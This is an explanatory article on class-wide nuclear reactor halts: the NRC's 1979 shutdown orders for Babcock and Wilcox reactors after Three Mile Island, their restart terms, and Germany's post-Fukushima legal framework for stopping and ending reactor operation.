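# Class-wide reactor halts after Three Mile Island and Fukushima in the United States and Germany

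## How reactors are licensed and stopped in the United States and Germany

A class-wide halt is an official stop to every installation that shares some feature, such as maker, design or age, whether or not each one has shown a fault. Two well-documented cases come from nuclear power. After the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the independent five-member agency that licenses reactors and can order them shut, required the owners of every operating reactor of the same make to shut down for repairs. It also issued no new reactor licences for a time. After the accident at Fukushima in Japan in March 2011, Germany ordered its oldest reactors to shut down for three months, and a law that came into force that August permanently ended the right to run eight reactors.

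### Heat after shutdown

The reactor that failed at Three Mile Island was a pressurized water reactor, as were four of the eight that Germany closed. In this type, uranium fuel sits in thin metal rods inside a steel vessel. Water flows past the rods at about 150 times atmospheric pressure, which keeps it liquid at around 300 degrees Celsius. Pumps drive this hot water through the steam generators, large heat exchangers full of tubes. A separate supply of water, the feedwater, boils on the other side of the tubes. The steam drives the turbine, condenses and returns to the steam generators as feedwater. If the feedwater stops, the steam generators boil dry, the water around the fuel heats up and expands, and the pressure climbs until a relief valve opens. Engineers call a sudden departure from normal operation like this a transient. Plants have a backup supply, the auxiliary feedwater, in case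 the main supply stops, and emergency pumps that can force water directly into the reactor.

A reactor keeps producing heat after it is shut down. Control rods drop into the core and end the chain reaction within seconds, but the unstable fragments of split uranium go on decaying, and this cannot be stopped. As a rule of thumb, the decay heat is 6 or 7 per cent of full power at the moment of shutdown, about 1 per cent an hour later and half a per cent after a day. In a core that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat, half a per cent is 15 megawatts, enough to boil away some 20 tonnes of cold water an hour. If no fresh water arrives, the water level falls below the top of the fuel, the metal casing of the fuel rods reacts with steam to produce hydrogen, and eventually the fuel melts.

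An order to shut down does not by itself make a plant safe, because the fuel still has to be cooled, which takes working pumps and a supply of power. But a shutdown does give operators more time to deal with failures. After some weeks offline, the fuel gives off a small fraction of one per cent of its former heat, and operators who lose a pump have many hours to respond, where they might have had minutes at full power.

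Reactors of one design share faults because their equipment and safety calculations are much the same. A few firms sold most of the reactors in the West, and each sold similar steam generators, valves and control systems to many utilities. A bad weld at one site is poor evidence about the next, but a design feature, such as the Three Mile Island type's steam generators, which held little water, is present at every plant of that make, including those with spotless records. The NRC reasoned along these lines within four days of the accident. Its bulletin of 1 April, *Nuclear Incident at Three Mile Island* (1979), told licensees that aspects of the event had "apparent generic applicability" to operating reactors made by Babcock and Wilcox, the firm that had built the failed one. It added that several aspects might apply more generally, so which reactors to include in the class was a matter of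 judgement from the start.

### The two accidents

On 28 March 1979 Unit 2 at Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg, lost its feedwater. A pressure relief valve then stuck open, and coolant poured out of the reactor through it. According to the NRC's own history, *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), the instrument readings were unclear, and the operators missed the signs of a leak and cut the emergency cooling water to a trickle. About half the core melted. Over five days some 144,000 people left the area, many of them after news that a hydrogen bubble in the vessel might explode. The NRC later established that the vessel held too little oxygen for an explosion. The containment building held, and of the 66 million curies of radioactive iodine-131 in the reactor, fewer than 20 curies escaped. Two decades of studies found no rise in cancer attributable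 to the accident. Regulators had planned chiefly for a break in a large pipe, but a minor mechanical failure, made far worse by the operators' errors, had destroyed the core. Similar malfunctions had happened at other plants before, but nobody had put the information together or passed it on.

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9 earthquake struck off the north-east coast of Japan. The three reactors running at the Fukushima Daiichi plant shut down automatically. They were boiling water reactors, in which the water turns to steam in the reactor vessel itself, but their fuel, like that of other reactors, still needed cooling after shutdown. The earthquake had cut the plant off from the grid, so diesel generators powered the cooling. Less than an hour later a tsunami flooded most of the generators and much of the electrical equipment. Over the next few days decay heat melted all three cores, hydrogen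 explosions wrecked several reactor buildings, and more than 100,000 people had to leave their homes. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, the Bundesverfassungsgericht, in its *Headnotes to the Judgment of the First Senate of 6 December 2016* (2016), attributed the meltdowns to the tsunami. Tsunami risk varies greatly from site to site, so the case for applying the lesson to other plants was less direct than in 1979, when the NRC could point to shared equipment.

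### Stopping, withholding and ending

A government that wants fewer reactors to run can do three quite different things, and accounts of both cases tend to blur them.

A government can order running plants to stop. The owner loses income during the stop but keeps the licence, and can restart once the authority lifts its order. The government can also withhold new licences. This does not affect reactors already in operation, and the cost falls on companies whose plants are half built or finished but idle. Or the legislature can end the right to operate by statute. The owner may then no longer use the plant to generate electricity, even if it is in perfect order.

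In 1979 the NRC shut down operating reactors and withheld new licences, but no statute took away the right to operate. In 2011 Germany also shut down operating reactors, and within five months it ended the right to run them. It had no new licences to withhold, because German law had ruled them out since 2002.

### Licences and orders in the United States

American reactors of that period were licensed in two steps, which Walker and Wellock trace to the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. A utility first applied for a construction permit. Regulators granted it if they had "reasonable assurance" that the company could build and run the plant at that site without undue risk to the public, and they did not require the final technical data at this stage. Once the plant was complete, the utility applied for a licence to load fuel and begin operation. Officials knew that allowing construction while safety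 questions were still open was disputable, but they saw no alternative given the state of the technology and the political commitment to develop it fast. A utility had spent nearly all the money for the plant by the time it applied for the operating licence, so a pause in licensing hurt most at that point.

The Atomic Energy Commission, which set up this system, was responsible for both promoting and regulating nuclear power. Congress split it up in 1974, and the NRC took over only the regulatory role in January 1975, four years before Unit 2 melted down.

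The NRC can modify, suspend or revoke an operating licence by serving an order on the holder. Under the present rule, *§ 2.202 Orders* in the eCFR (the federal government's online code of regulations), the order must either allege violations or cite "potentially hazardous conditions or other facts" that the NRC considers sufficient grounds. Without the second ground, a class-wide halt would hardly be feasible, because the operators of most plants in any class will have done nothing wrong.

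A licensee normally has 20 days to answer an order under oath and demand a hearing, and others whom the order may harm can request one in the same period. But the NRC can give an order immediate effect if it finds that public health, safety or interest requires this, or that a violation was wilful, and it has to state its reasons. The plant then shuts before the order is contested. The licensee can ask the presiding officer to set the immediate effect aside on the ground that the order rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error" and lacks adequate evidence. The licensee has to produce evidence for this, after which the NRC staff bears the burden of persuasion. The presiding officer may not suspend the order in the meantime, and even a ruling in the licensee's favour has no force until the Commission acts on it.

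That is the wording as of July 2026. Much of its detail dates only from a 1991 rewrite, so not all of it applied in 1979. The power to act immediately is older. In a paper on the proposed changes, the NRC described the rules then in force as already allowing orders to take effect immediately to protect public health, safety or interest, or after wilful misconduct.

A licensee may also consent to an order. Under the current rule, written consent waives the hearing and any later challenge to the agreed points, in court or elsewhere, and the order has the same force as one issued after a full hearing. Consent also exempts the NRC from its backfitting rule, which otherwise requires it to justify changes it imposes on a plant after licensing. The NRC issues a confirmatory order to make binding what a licensee has already agreed to do. Such an order suits both sides in a crisis, because the agency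 avoids litigation and the company keeps some say over the terms of its shutdown.

Revocation is the most severe measure. Under the U.S. Code, the NRC must follow the general federal procedure for withdrawing licences, which gives the holder written notice and a chance to correct the problem, except in wilful or urgent cases. After revocation, the NRC may take back the nuclear material. In cases of extreme importance to national security or public health, it may enter the plant and run it before following the usual procedures. The power to run the plant makes sense only because nuclear fuel keeps producing decay heat after shutdown, so a reactor still needs a crew after its owner loses the licence.

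### Supervision in Germany

The German Atomic Energy Act dates from 1959. Licences under it had no time limit, but the authorities could add conditions later or revoke a licence, in principle with compensation. The federation makes the law, and the states apply it. Each state government designates a top-level authority, usually its environment ministry, to supervise the reactors in the state. That authority acts on behalf of the federation and takes instructions from the federal environment ministry under Article 85(3) of the constitution, the Basic Law. A federal minister can therefore decide that a plant should stop, but the state authority has to issue the order and defend it if the operator sues.

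Section 19(3) of the Act gives the authority the power to stop a plant. The fullest contemporary interpretation of it is *„Moratorium“ der Verlängerung der Laufzeit von Kernkraftwerken*, which the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, the federal parliament's research staff, finished on 22 March 2011. The authority may order an end to a state of affairs on either of two grounds.

Section 19(3) of Germany's Atomic Energy Act lets the supervisory authority act on either of two grounds. The first is unlawfulness, where the state of affairs conflicts with the Act, its regulations, the licence or a condition the authority added later. The second is danger, where ionising radiation may endanger life, health or property. The first ground does not apply to a plant that keeps to its licence, so a halt of many plants at once depends almost entirely on the second.

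German lawyers take the core meaning of danger from police law. It is a situation that will probably harm a protected interest if events run their expected course, and the greater the possible harm, the lower the probability that the authority has to show. This helps a nuclear supervisor, because the worst case is a meltdown. Lawyers disagreed about whether a supervisor may also act on a suspicion of danger (*Gefahrenverdacht*), where harm has been neither ruled out nor established. The jurist Fritz Ossenbühl and others held that suspicion does not satisfy section 19(3), since otherwise a supervisor could interfere with a valid licence at any time by citing remote, hypothetical scenarios. Their opponents, who had one higher state court on their side, pointed to the section's wording, under which it is enough that dangers *may* arise. They also pointed to the licensing rules, which demand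 precautions against risks well below the level of danger, and saw no reason for a supervisor to tolerate a plant that the state could no longer approve. Without some limit, that argument would make every licence depend on the latest state of science, although a licence without a time limit appears to promise more security than that.

A related question was whether something new must have come to light. Many writers accepted only dangers that the licensing authority had overlooked or that became known afterwards, though new scientific knowledge could count even if the plant and its surroundings had not changed. It was unsettled whether officials may also judge old facts more severely. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste knew of no ruling by Germany's highest courts on any of these questions, which later came before judges in the lawsuits over the Biblis plant. The NRC's rule uses the phrase "mere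 suspicion" to draw a similar boundary, but only for deciding whether an order takes effect at once.

Whatever the threshold, the authority must show that the conditions exist and examine each plant separately. A class-wide halt fits poorly with this requirement because it is based on a feature the plants share, while section 19(3) concerns the state of an individual plant. If the conditions are met, the authority can decide whether and how to act. For instance, it can order protective measures and leave the plant running.

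If the authority does stop the plant, the stop is provisional. According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste, officials typically use it to gain time to check whether a plant needs new conditions or should lose its licence. They can order a permanent stop only if the operator never had a necessary licence or has lost it through a revocation that is no longer open to appeal. The authority may revoke a licence if, for example, a requirement for it is no longer met or the operator has broken the rules seriously or repeatedly, and nobody has remedied this within a reasonable time. It must revoke the licence if there is a considerable danger to workers or the public that added conditions cannot remove in time. A general change of mind about nuclear risk would probably not be enough. The state that revokes a licence also owes the operator appropriate compensation, unless the operator obtained the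 licence with false information, gave cause for the revocation by its own conduct, or ran a plant that had itself become a considerable danger. A temporary order is therefore much easier to use when a government wants to act quickly.

The research staff thought it legally doubtful that officials could have closed the whole German fleet with 17 separate orders, one for each reactor, even if each plant met the conditions. The Act allowed a licensed plant to run until it had produced a fixed amount of electricity, and only parliament could decide to abandon that scheme. For the same reason, the cabinet could not suspend the fixed amounts on its own.

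### Electricity volumes instead of closing dates

Those amounts came out of a bargain. The federal government that took office after the 1998 election wanted to end nuclear power, and it negotiated with the utilities partly to avoid lawsuits over compensation. The two sides settled on 14 June 2000 and signed a year later. The full German text of the Constitutional Court's judgment, the Bundesverfassungsgericht's *Leitsätze zum Urteil des Ersten Senats vom 6. Dezember 2016* (2016), explains the calculation. The agreement contained no closing dates. Each plant received a residual electricity volume, the most it could still produce from 1 January 2000 onwards:

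residual volume = years left out of 32 × reference output × 1.055

The reference output was the average of the plant's five best years between 1990 and 1999. A plant with ten years left and a reference output of 8 terawatt-hours (TWh) would have received 84.4 TWh. The negotiators chose 32 years because they assumed that a reactor would have paid for itself by then, and they also wanted to allow a reasonable profit.

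A limit on how much electricity a reactor may produce works differently from a closing date. An idle reactor does not use up its allowance, so a temporary stop postpones production without cancelling it. Owners could also transfer allowances from older plants to newer ones and from smaller plants to larger ones. The utility RWE received an allowance of 107.25 TWh for its Mülheim-Kärlich reactor, which would never run again, to use at other plants. The reactor had operated for only 13 months before a court struck down its first construction permit. In return for the allowance, RWE dropped a damages claim against the state of Rhineland-Palatinate and its application for a new licence.

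A law of 22 April 2002 wrote the agreement into the Atomic Energy Act. From then on, a plant's right to produce power lapsed when it had used up its allotted volume of electricity, rather than on a fixed date.

The coalition of Christian Democrats and Free Democrats that came to power in 2009 wanted to use nuclear energy for longer, as a "bridging technology". Parliament granted reactors, including the oldest, additional electricity volumes in the 11th Amendment to the Act, dated 8 December 2010. The Bundesverfassungsgericht (Constitutional Court) puts these at more than 1,804 TWh, an average of 12 years of production per plant and nearly double what remained of the 2002 allowances. On 28 February 2011, eleven days before the tsunami reached Fukushima, opponents asked the court to declare the extension void. Their application, BBH's *Antrag auf Normenkontrolle des Gesetzes zur Laufzeitverlaengerung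 der Atomkraftwerke im Wortlaut* (2011), invoked Articles 78 and 87c of the Basic Law, which concern the consent of the Bundesrat, the chamber of the states.

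## The 1979 orders that idled the Babcock and Wilcox reactors

When Unit 2 at Three Mile Island melted down on 28 March 1979, nine Babcock and Wilcox reactors were licensed to operate in the United States, including the two at Three Mile Island. The NRC issued its first shutdown orders for the others on 7 May, 40 days after the accident, and the last on 17 May. By 10 May only two of the reactors were still running. In the seven weeks between the accident and the last order, the agency's staff had to work out which causes of the accident were common to Babcock and Wilcox reactors and which were specific to one plant and its crew, while the owners negotiated the terms of their shutdowns.

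### The April bulletins

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began with bulletins, notices in which its inspection office asks licensees to check something and report back. A plant can keep running while its owner prepares the answer. *Bulletin 79-05* (1979), issued on 1 April, gave owners of Babcock and Wilcox reactors ten days to look for similar transients in their own plant's history, check the position of every safety-related valve, and make sure that crews would not override automatic safety equipment without good cause. The NRC sent the bulletin to owners of other reactors for information only.

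Four days later, on 5 April, the staff issued a more specific bulletin, reprinted in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Report of the Bulletins and Orders Task Force* (1980). The staff listed six failures behind the damage to the core and the release of radioactivity. Valves on both auxiliary feedwater lines were closed when the accident began. The list also included the stuck relief valve and the early cut in the emergency injection. The staff traced the early cut to the pressurizer, the tank that controls the reactor's pressure, because its water gauge showed a high level when steam had replaced much of the water. The operators later ran the injection only on and off, apparently for the same reason. The containment building did not seal itself when the injection started, so a pump automatically moved radioactive water into a neighbouring building, where some of it overflowed and gave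 off most of the radioactive gas that left the site. The operators also stopped the main coolant pumps when steam pockets kept the water from circulating without them.

Some of these failures, such as the closed valves, were specific to Three Mile Island on the day of the accident. But the gauge could mislead operators at any pressurized water reactor, because steam elsewhere in the system can push water up into the pressurizer, making the gauge read high while the core is losing coolant. The first two bulletins therefore gave only weak grounds for singling out Babcock and Wilcox reactors.

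On 21 April the NRC issued instructions specifically for Babcock and Wilcox reactors. When the coolant pumps stop, water can still move through the reactor by natural circulation, because hot water rises out of the core and cooler water sinks from the steam generators. This had failed for the first two hours at Three Mile Island. The NRC told owners to make sure the reactor water was below its boiling point before they relied on natural circulation, and to raise the water level in the steam generators by hand if conditions were abnormal. It also had them change the pressures at which the reactor shut itself down and the relief valve opened. Babcock and Wilcox had supplied a graph for this change the day before, showing how high the pressure would peak after a loss of feedwater at different shutdown settings.

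On 5 April the NRC told Babcock and Wilcox owners to keep at least one coolant pump running in each loop after the emergency injection started, and it soon gave the owners of other pressurized water reactors similar instructions. Westinghouse, the largest maker of such reactors, generally held that operators should stop all the pumps promptly if coolant was leaking. After meetings and more detailed analyses, the NRC reversed the instruction for all pressurized water reactors on 26 July. The original instruction could have made some leaks worse, because running pumps can drive more water out through a small leak, and if they then fail, too little may be left to cover the core.

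### Five features of one design

On 25 April, Harold Denton's Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation, part of the NRC staff, gave the commissioners a status report on the Babcock and Wilcox reactors. The commissioners adopted its main finding in their orders. In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Order* (1979) for Rancho Seco, a plant near Sacramento, they wrote that these reactors appeared to be "unusually sensitive to certain off-normal transient conditions originating in the secondary system", the circuit of feedwater and steam on the turbine's side of the plant. They attributed the sensitivity to five features.

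The steam generators in Babcock and Wilcox reactors held little water because the feedwater boiled completely in a single pass along a tall bundle of straight tubes and left as dry steam. The other American makers of pressurized water reactors used generators whose tubes stood in a larger pool, which would keep absorbing heat for many minutes if the feedwater stopped. At Three Mile Island, where the auxiliary supply was also blocked, the generators boiled dry in less than two minutes.

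A loss of feedwater did not directly trigger an automatic shutdown, or trip, of the reactor. The reactor tripped only after heat that the steam generators were no longer removing had raised its pressure to a set limit. At Three Mile Island this took about eight seconds, during which the chain reaction kept adding heat.

The relief valve was set to open at 2,255 pounds per square inch, below the 2,355 at which the reactor tripped, so an ordinary loss of feedwater was enough to open the valve. Each time it opened, it could stick open and leak. This was the one feature that owners could change at once, and the bulletin of 21 April had them lower the trip setting to 2,300 pounds per square inch and raise the valve setting to 2,450. After that, a loss of feedwater would normally trip the reactor without opening the valve.

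The plants also relied on Babcock and Wilcox's integrated control system, which adjusted reactor power, feedwater and turbine together. This saved the operators work in normal running, but the system also regulated the auxiliary feedwater, so one electrical fault could both start a transient and disrupt the response to it. Something similar happened at Rancho Seco in March 1978, when an operator changing a light bulb on a control panel dropped it and caused a short circuit. The control system received false instrument readings and cut the feedwater. When the supply returned, the reactor cooled much faster than its limits allowed.

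The steam generators stood low beside the reactor vessel. Natural circulation is stronger when the water cools well above the point where it is heated, so low generators gave a weak flow that a pocket of steam could block more easily. The NRC therefore wanted a high water level in the generators, which raised the place where the reactor water gave up its heat. Spraying auxiliary feedwater in near the top had the same effect.

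The NRC had licensed all of these features and none broke a rule, but its staff objected to their combined effect. Power cuts and feedwater failures happen regularly over a plant's life. To get through them, a Babcock and Wilcox reactor depended more than competing designs on the auxiliary feedwater, the control system and the emergency injection, and it left the crew less time to correct a mistake. Evidence also came from Davis-Besse in Ohio, another reactor of the same make, where in September 1977 the feedwater had failed, the relief valve had stuck open, and the operators had cut back the emergency injection. That reactor was running at only 9 per cent of full power, and after about 20 minutes an operator closed a second valve behind the stuck one.

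Davis-Besse had only four of the five features. Its steam generators were mounted higher than those at the other plants, so its natural circulation was stronger. It was in the class because Babcock and Wilcox made it, and those four features were reason enough to keep it there.

### The last week of April

The commissioners met several times in the week of the staff report. On 25 April they heard a short statement from the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group critical of the nuclear industry, which urged them to shut down every Babcock and Wilcox plant at once, until the accident was understood and each plant had measures in place to prevent a repeat. TIME's *Nixing Nukes* reported that the agency had been debating this step since the accident, with some critics calling for every nuclear plant in the country to be shut down and others warning against losing so much generating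 capacity just before the summer.

The companies acted before the commissioners voted. Duke Power, owner of the three Oconee reactors in South Carolina, wrote to Denton on 26 April with its proposed changes. The Sacramento Municipal Utility District, which owned Rancho Seco, sent its commitments the next day and shut the reactor down on 28 April. Talks between the staff and the other owners continued into May.

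When the Rancho Seco order came before a hearing, California's energy commission complained about the speed of these talks. It argued that nobody had carefully analysed what the plant needed, and that the staff and the utility had put the list together almost overnight, favouring measures that could be finished quickly so that the reactor could restart. Only two days passed between the staff report and the utility's letter, which supports the charge of haste. It is harder to judge whether haste made the measures poor, because the staff had been studying Babcock and Wilcox reactors for weeks and the measures correspond quite closely to the design features it had identified.

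### Orders for seven reactors

On the afternoon of Monday 7 May, the commissioners voted 5–0 in a public session to approve orders for Rancho Seco and the three Oconee units. *Affirmation Session 79-11*, the record made by the Commission's secretary (Chilk, 1979), described the orders as confirming agreements that the staff had reached with the licensees. The orders took effect on issuance and were to last until the owners had satisfactorily completed the listed actions. Orders for the remaining three operating plants followed within ten days.

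| Reactor | Owner | State before the order | Date of order (1979) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rancho Seco | Sacramento Municipal Utility District | Shut since 28 April | 7 May |
| Oconee 3 | Duke Power | Stopped ahead of Units 1 and 2 | 7 May |
| Oconee 1 and 2 | Duke Power | Running, and still running on 10 May | 7 May |
| Crystal River 3 | Florida Power | Shut by 10 May | 16 May |
| Davis-Besse 1 | Toledo Edison | Shut by 10 May | 16 May |
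| Arkansas Nuclear One 1 | Arkansas Power & Light | Shut by 10 May | 17 May |
| Three Mile Island 1 | Metropolitan Edison | Shut for refuelling since February | 2 July |

Three Mile Island 1, the undamaged twin of the reactor that melted, was about to restart after refuelling when the accident happened. The NRC left it out of the May series of orders, and later ordered it to stay shut until the commissioners themselves decided otherwise after a public hearing.

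The Rancho Seco order is a good example of what the owners had agreed to. The reactor could not restart until the utility had done five things:

- make the auxiliary feedwater start sooner and more reliably, through a series of steps that it had set out in its letter of 27 April;
- write procedures for starting and controlling the auxiliary feedwater without the integrated control system, and put them into use;
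- install a hard-wired trip, so that the loss of the main feedwater or a shutdown of the turbine would stop the reactor directly;
- finish its calculations for small leaks and turn them into instructions for the operators;
- have in the control room one senior operator who had practised the Three Mile Island accident on Babcock and Wilcox's simulator.

The first two items made it less likely that a control system fault would leave the steam generators dry. The new trip could shut the reactor down before it heated up and built pressure. The work on small leaks addressed the earlier focus on large pipe breaks. When a large pipe breaks, the pressure collapses and emergency water pours in, but in a small leak the pressure can stay high for a long time. The steam generators then still have to remove heat, and the crew has to recognise a loss of coolant that the gauges may not show.

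The utility could meet four further commitments after the restart. It would give the NRC a schedule for more changes to the auxiliary feedwater system. It would submit a study, which Babcock and Wilcox was already preparing, of how the integrated control system could fail and how each failure would affect the plant. It would rebuild the new trip to "safety grade", the standard for equipment that has to work in an accident, with duplicate components and separate power supplies. For the restart, the trip needed to be only "control grade", the ordinary standard for plant controls. The utility would also train the rest of its operators on the simulator by the end of June.

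A short halt required this two-stage arrangement. An owner could run new wiring to the trip circuit in weeks, whereas a safety-grade version needed design work, special components and NRC review. The reactor would therefore run for a time with a trip that the NRC itself considered provisional and a control system whose weaknesses nobody had yet fully analysed. The argument for accepting this was that even the provisional trip removed the delay that had allowed heat to build up at Three Mile Island, and that the changed pressure settings already kept the relief valve closed in most transients.

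The restart terms differed by plant. Rancho Seco needed one trained senior operator in the control room to restart. At Oconee, all the licensed operators assigned to the control rooms had to complete the simulator training first, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission noted in its review of Duke's work.

### What the owners' consent changed

The Sacramento utility had already shut Rancho Seco voluntarily when the commissioners voted, but the order took away its power to decide when to restart. After 7 May, it could not reopen the plant until Denton, as Director of Nuclear Reactor Regulation, found that it had completed the five short-term actions.

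Commissioner Peter Bradford voted for the orders but would have preferred stricter wording, under which the plants could restart only on a further order of the Commission. The five commissioners would then have had to take responsibility for each restart by a public vote. His colleagues instead left the decision to the Director, a senior official who checked the work against a list. The NRC later chose an arrangement for Three Mile Island 1 that was close to what Bradford had asked for.

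Because the owners consented, the NRC did not have to justify to an unwilling utility why five lawful design features were reason enough to close a plant with no accident on its record. The 1979 orders therefore give little guidance on how strong the evidence must be when owners refuse. The owners were not entirely free to refuse, because they made their offers while the commissioners were openly discussing forced shutdowns, and an imposed order might have come with worse terms. The orders do show that an agency with undoubted power to act can get a whole class of plants closed by agreement in about six weeks.

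People outside the agreement had fewer ways to influence it. They could request a hearing, and Rancho Seco had one, but neither the request nor the hearing kept the plant shut once the Director was satisfied.

### Two Oconee reactors that kept running

The Oconee order let Duke temporarily keep Units 1 and 2 running, although they had the same design and weaknesses as Unit 3. On 10 May the Union of Concerned Scientists petitioned the commissioners to reconsider and to shut both units immediately. Ellyn Weiss, its general counsel, argued that the exception had been made because of electricity supply. The commissioners had believed that closing the whole station would leave Duke's region short of power, and in her view they had been given misleading information. In an analysis submitted with the petition, Vince Taylor concluded that the Virginia–Carolinas area had more than enough reserve capacity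 without Oconee.

Chilk (1979) sent the Commission's refusal on 18 May. He wrote that the commissioners had decided, "without regard for questions of power availability", that protecting public health and safety did not require an immediate shutdown of all three units. The petition raised no safety question that the order had not already dealt with, so there was nothing to reconsider. The letter's last paragraph gave Bradford's separate view. He believed that power supply had been relevant to the timing of the shutdown, "at least to his judgment", but he regarded the petition as moot for practical purposes.

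If power supply played no part in the decision, as the Commission answered, then Taylor's analysis of the region's reserve is irrelevant. The answer is less convincing as an explanation of the exception, because the letter contains no technical reason why two of three identical reactors could safely keep running and the third could not. There may have been one. Duke's plan involved connecting the three units' auxiliary feedwater, and an NRC reviewer had asked whether one failure could then cut off water to several of them. The staff replied that it had considered this and found no problem, but would confirm it before the restart. Still, Bradford had voted for the same order, and he said that electricity had influenced him. Either the commissioners had different reasons for the same decision, which is common, or the letter presented their reasoning as more consistent than it was.

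The power companies applied pressure. On 4 May the president of Mississippi Power & Light, Donald Lutken, sent a telegram about how closing the nine Babcock and Wilcox plants would affect the reserve for the summer peak. Thad Cochran, a Mississippi politician, forwarded it to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In its reply to him, the Commission (1979) acknowledged the economic hardship, said that it had tried to avoid unnecessary delay, and pointed out that the last plant had been cleared to restart on 6 July, before the usual summer peak. It said its orders had affected seven operating units.

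Bradford's view that the petition was moot is understandable, since Duke documented its changes in submissions of 7 and 9 May and the Director accepted them. The dispute therefore concerned a few days or weeks of operation at two reactors. It mattered mainly because it openly raised the question of whether a regulator may stagger a safety shutdown to maintain the electricity supply.

### Where the class ended

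On 11 April the NRC told the owners of all pressurized water reactors not made by Babcock and Wilcox that several aspects of the accident applied to every light water reactor, meaning every reactor cooled by ordinary water, and gave them 14 days to answer. On 14 April it sent separate versions of this message to owners of plants made by Westinghouse and by Combustion Engineering, the other two American makers of pressurized water reactors. The same day it sent one to owners of boiling water reactors, who had ten days to reply and 30 to propose any changes needed in the technical rules of their licences.

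These bulletins dealt mostly with the crew's mistakes. Operators were to learn how serious it had been to block both lines of a safety system at once, to leave automatic safety equipment alone unless they had carefully reviewed the state of the plant, and not to act on a single gauge if another could confirm it. These lessons applied to any manufacturer's reactors, but the shutdown orders rested on the physical features of one design. The less water a plant's steam generators held, the stronger the argument for shutting it down before modifying it. A Westinghouse crew that made the same errors would probably have had more time to notice them.

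On 29 March, the day after the accident, William Lochstet of the Environmental Coalition on Nuclear Power, based in State College, Pennsylvania, petitioned the NRC to suspend the licence of every pressurized water reactor, not just those built by Babcock and Wilcox. NRC rules require each plant to have emergency cooling that keeps the fuel below a set temperature in a range of postulated accidents, including the complete break of the largest pipe. The accident at Three Mile Island had begun with something less severe, yet fuel had melted. Lochstet argued that the calculations behind the licences were therefore wrong and that the licences had no valid basis.

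The argument that the melted fuel discredited the emergency cooling calculations has some force. But the calculations predict what the cooling will do if it runs, and at Three Mile Island the operators had throttled it. The accident therefore showed that the calculations left out a way for the system to fail, in which a crew misreads its instruments and turns the cooling down, but not that they gave wrong answers for a working system. All pressurized water reactors shared this weakness, as the April bulletins implied, but better procedures and training could address it while plants kept running.

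In a letter of 23 November, *Suspension of All Operating Licenses*, Denton (1979) told Lochstet that the NRC was treating his request under its procedure for public petitions and would decide "within a reasonable time". Almost eight months had passed since an emergency petition for immediate action, and more than four since the last Babcock and Wilcox plant named in the May orders had been cleared to run. The NRC never suspended all pressurized water reactors, so the delay had much the same effect as a refusal.

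### The five reactors of 13 March

On 13 March 1979, two weeks before the accident, the NRC ordered another class of reactors, five in the eastern states, to shut down because of an earthquake risk. *Five large nuclear power plants being shut down* (1979), an Associated Press report in the Fort Myers News-Press, lists them as Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania, two units at Surry in Virginia, Maine Yankee, and James FitzPatrick in New York. Their combined capacity was 4,107 megawatts.

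The plants in this class shared an arithmetic error. Engineers had used computer programs to calculate the stress that an earthquake would put on the plants' piping. An earthquake shakes a pipe in several directions at once, and the faulty method added the resulting forces with their plus and minus signs, so some of them cancelled out. The pipes might therefore have been weaker in an earthquake than stated in the licence papers, and some of them carried essential cooling water. The reactors were of different makes and types. Those at Surry and Beaver Valley came from Westinghouse and Maine Yankee's from Combustion Engineering, while FitzPatrick's was a General Electric boiling water reactor.

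The NRC issued orders to show cause without negotiating. The plants had to close within 48 hours unless their owners could prove that the vital piping would withstand an earthquake. Denton said openly that the owners had no chance of meeting the deadline, and he expected the plants to be shut for a month or more. He foresaw local power shortages, higher bills and extra demand for oil when it was already scarce, but said that the agency was not allowed to weigh the economic and social consequences of its safety decisions. The Commission would take the same position over Oconee two months later, though Bradford departed from it at least in part.

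The contrast looks bad for the NRC, which gave owners two days to deal with the risk of an earthquake that might not come in a plant's lifetime, but took 40 days to issue an order after the meltdown at Three Mile Island. Part of the explanation is that the two faults required different kinds of work. In March the agency knew what was wrong, and the owners had to redo the calculations and strengthen any pipe that failed them. The NRC could release each plant individually once its pipes passed. In April the agency was still finding out what had happened, had to decide how to make Babcock and Wilcox reactors safer, and needed the owners and the manufacturer to help design the changes.

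## How the Babcock and Wilcox reactors returned to service

Before an owner could restart a reactor under the May orders, Denton had to find that the owner had taken the listed short-term steps, that the required analyses were acceptable and that the new procedures were appropriate. His staff checked the plant on site and explained the basis for these findings in a written safety evaluation. The orders did not require him to find that the plant as a whole was safe.

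The list of short-term actions was also weaker than the one his staff had first drawn up. Ellison and Lancher (1980), in *California Energy Commission's Proposed Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law*, quoted the staff's report of 25 April. It said that before any restart the NRC needed the results of a study of how the integrated control system could fail, action on those results, and a full-time control room operator whose only job was to take prompt manual action. The next day, according to testimony cited in the same document, Denton telephoned the Sacramento utility's managers and told them that Duke Power had proposed its own restart terms and that the staff would accept them. The managers feared a shutdown with no stated conditions for ending it, so they adapted Duke's list to Rancho Seco. The adapted list let the utility deliver the failure study after the restart and replaced the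 dedicated operator with a senior operator who had simulator training.

### The release of Rancho Seco

The Sacramento utility described its work in a submission of 14 May and seven further letters, the last dated 6 June. The staff's review, which the NRC (1979) issued with the release on 27 June, addressed each of the five actions.

Babcock and Wilcox had calculated that the steam generators needed about 760 gallons of auxiliary feedwater a minute to carry away the early decay heat and the heat from the coolant pumps. In tests, each of Rancho Seco's two auxiliary pumps delivered at least 780. The utility clamped ultrasonic flow meters to the pipes so that the crew in the control room could see whether water was reaching each steam generator. Because closed valves had blocked both auxiliary feedwater lines at Three Mile Island, Rancho Seco stationed a worker at the key valve during every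 pump test, in constant contact with the control room, and had a second person check the valve positions afterwards.

The new trip took its signal from a relay on the turbine and two pressure switches on the main feedwater pumps. An NRC inspector confirmed that the trip had passed its tests, and the utility promised to repeat them every month.

For small leaks, the staff relied on a Babcock and Wilcox study covering all the company's plants of this type. One calculation assumed a hole of 0.01 square feet, about 3.4 centimetres across, and no feedwater for the first 20 minutes. The fuel casing stayed under 800 degrees Fahrenheit (about 430 Celsius), far below the legal limit of 2,200. But in a complete loss of main feedwater, the study showed the core staying covered only if the crew started the auxiliary feedwater or two emergency injection pumps within 20 minutes.

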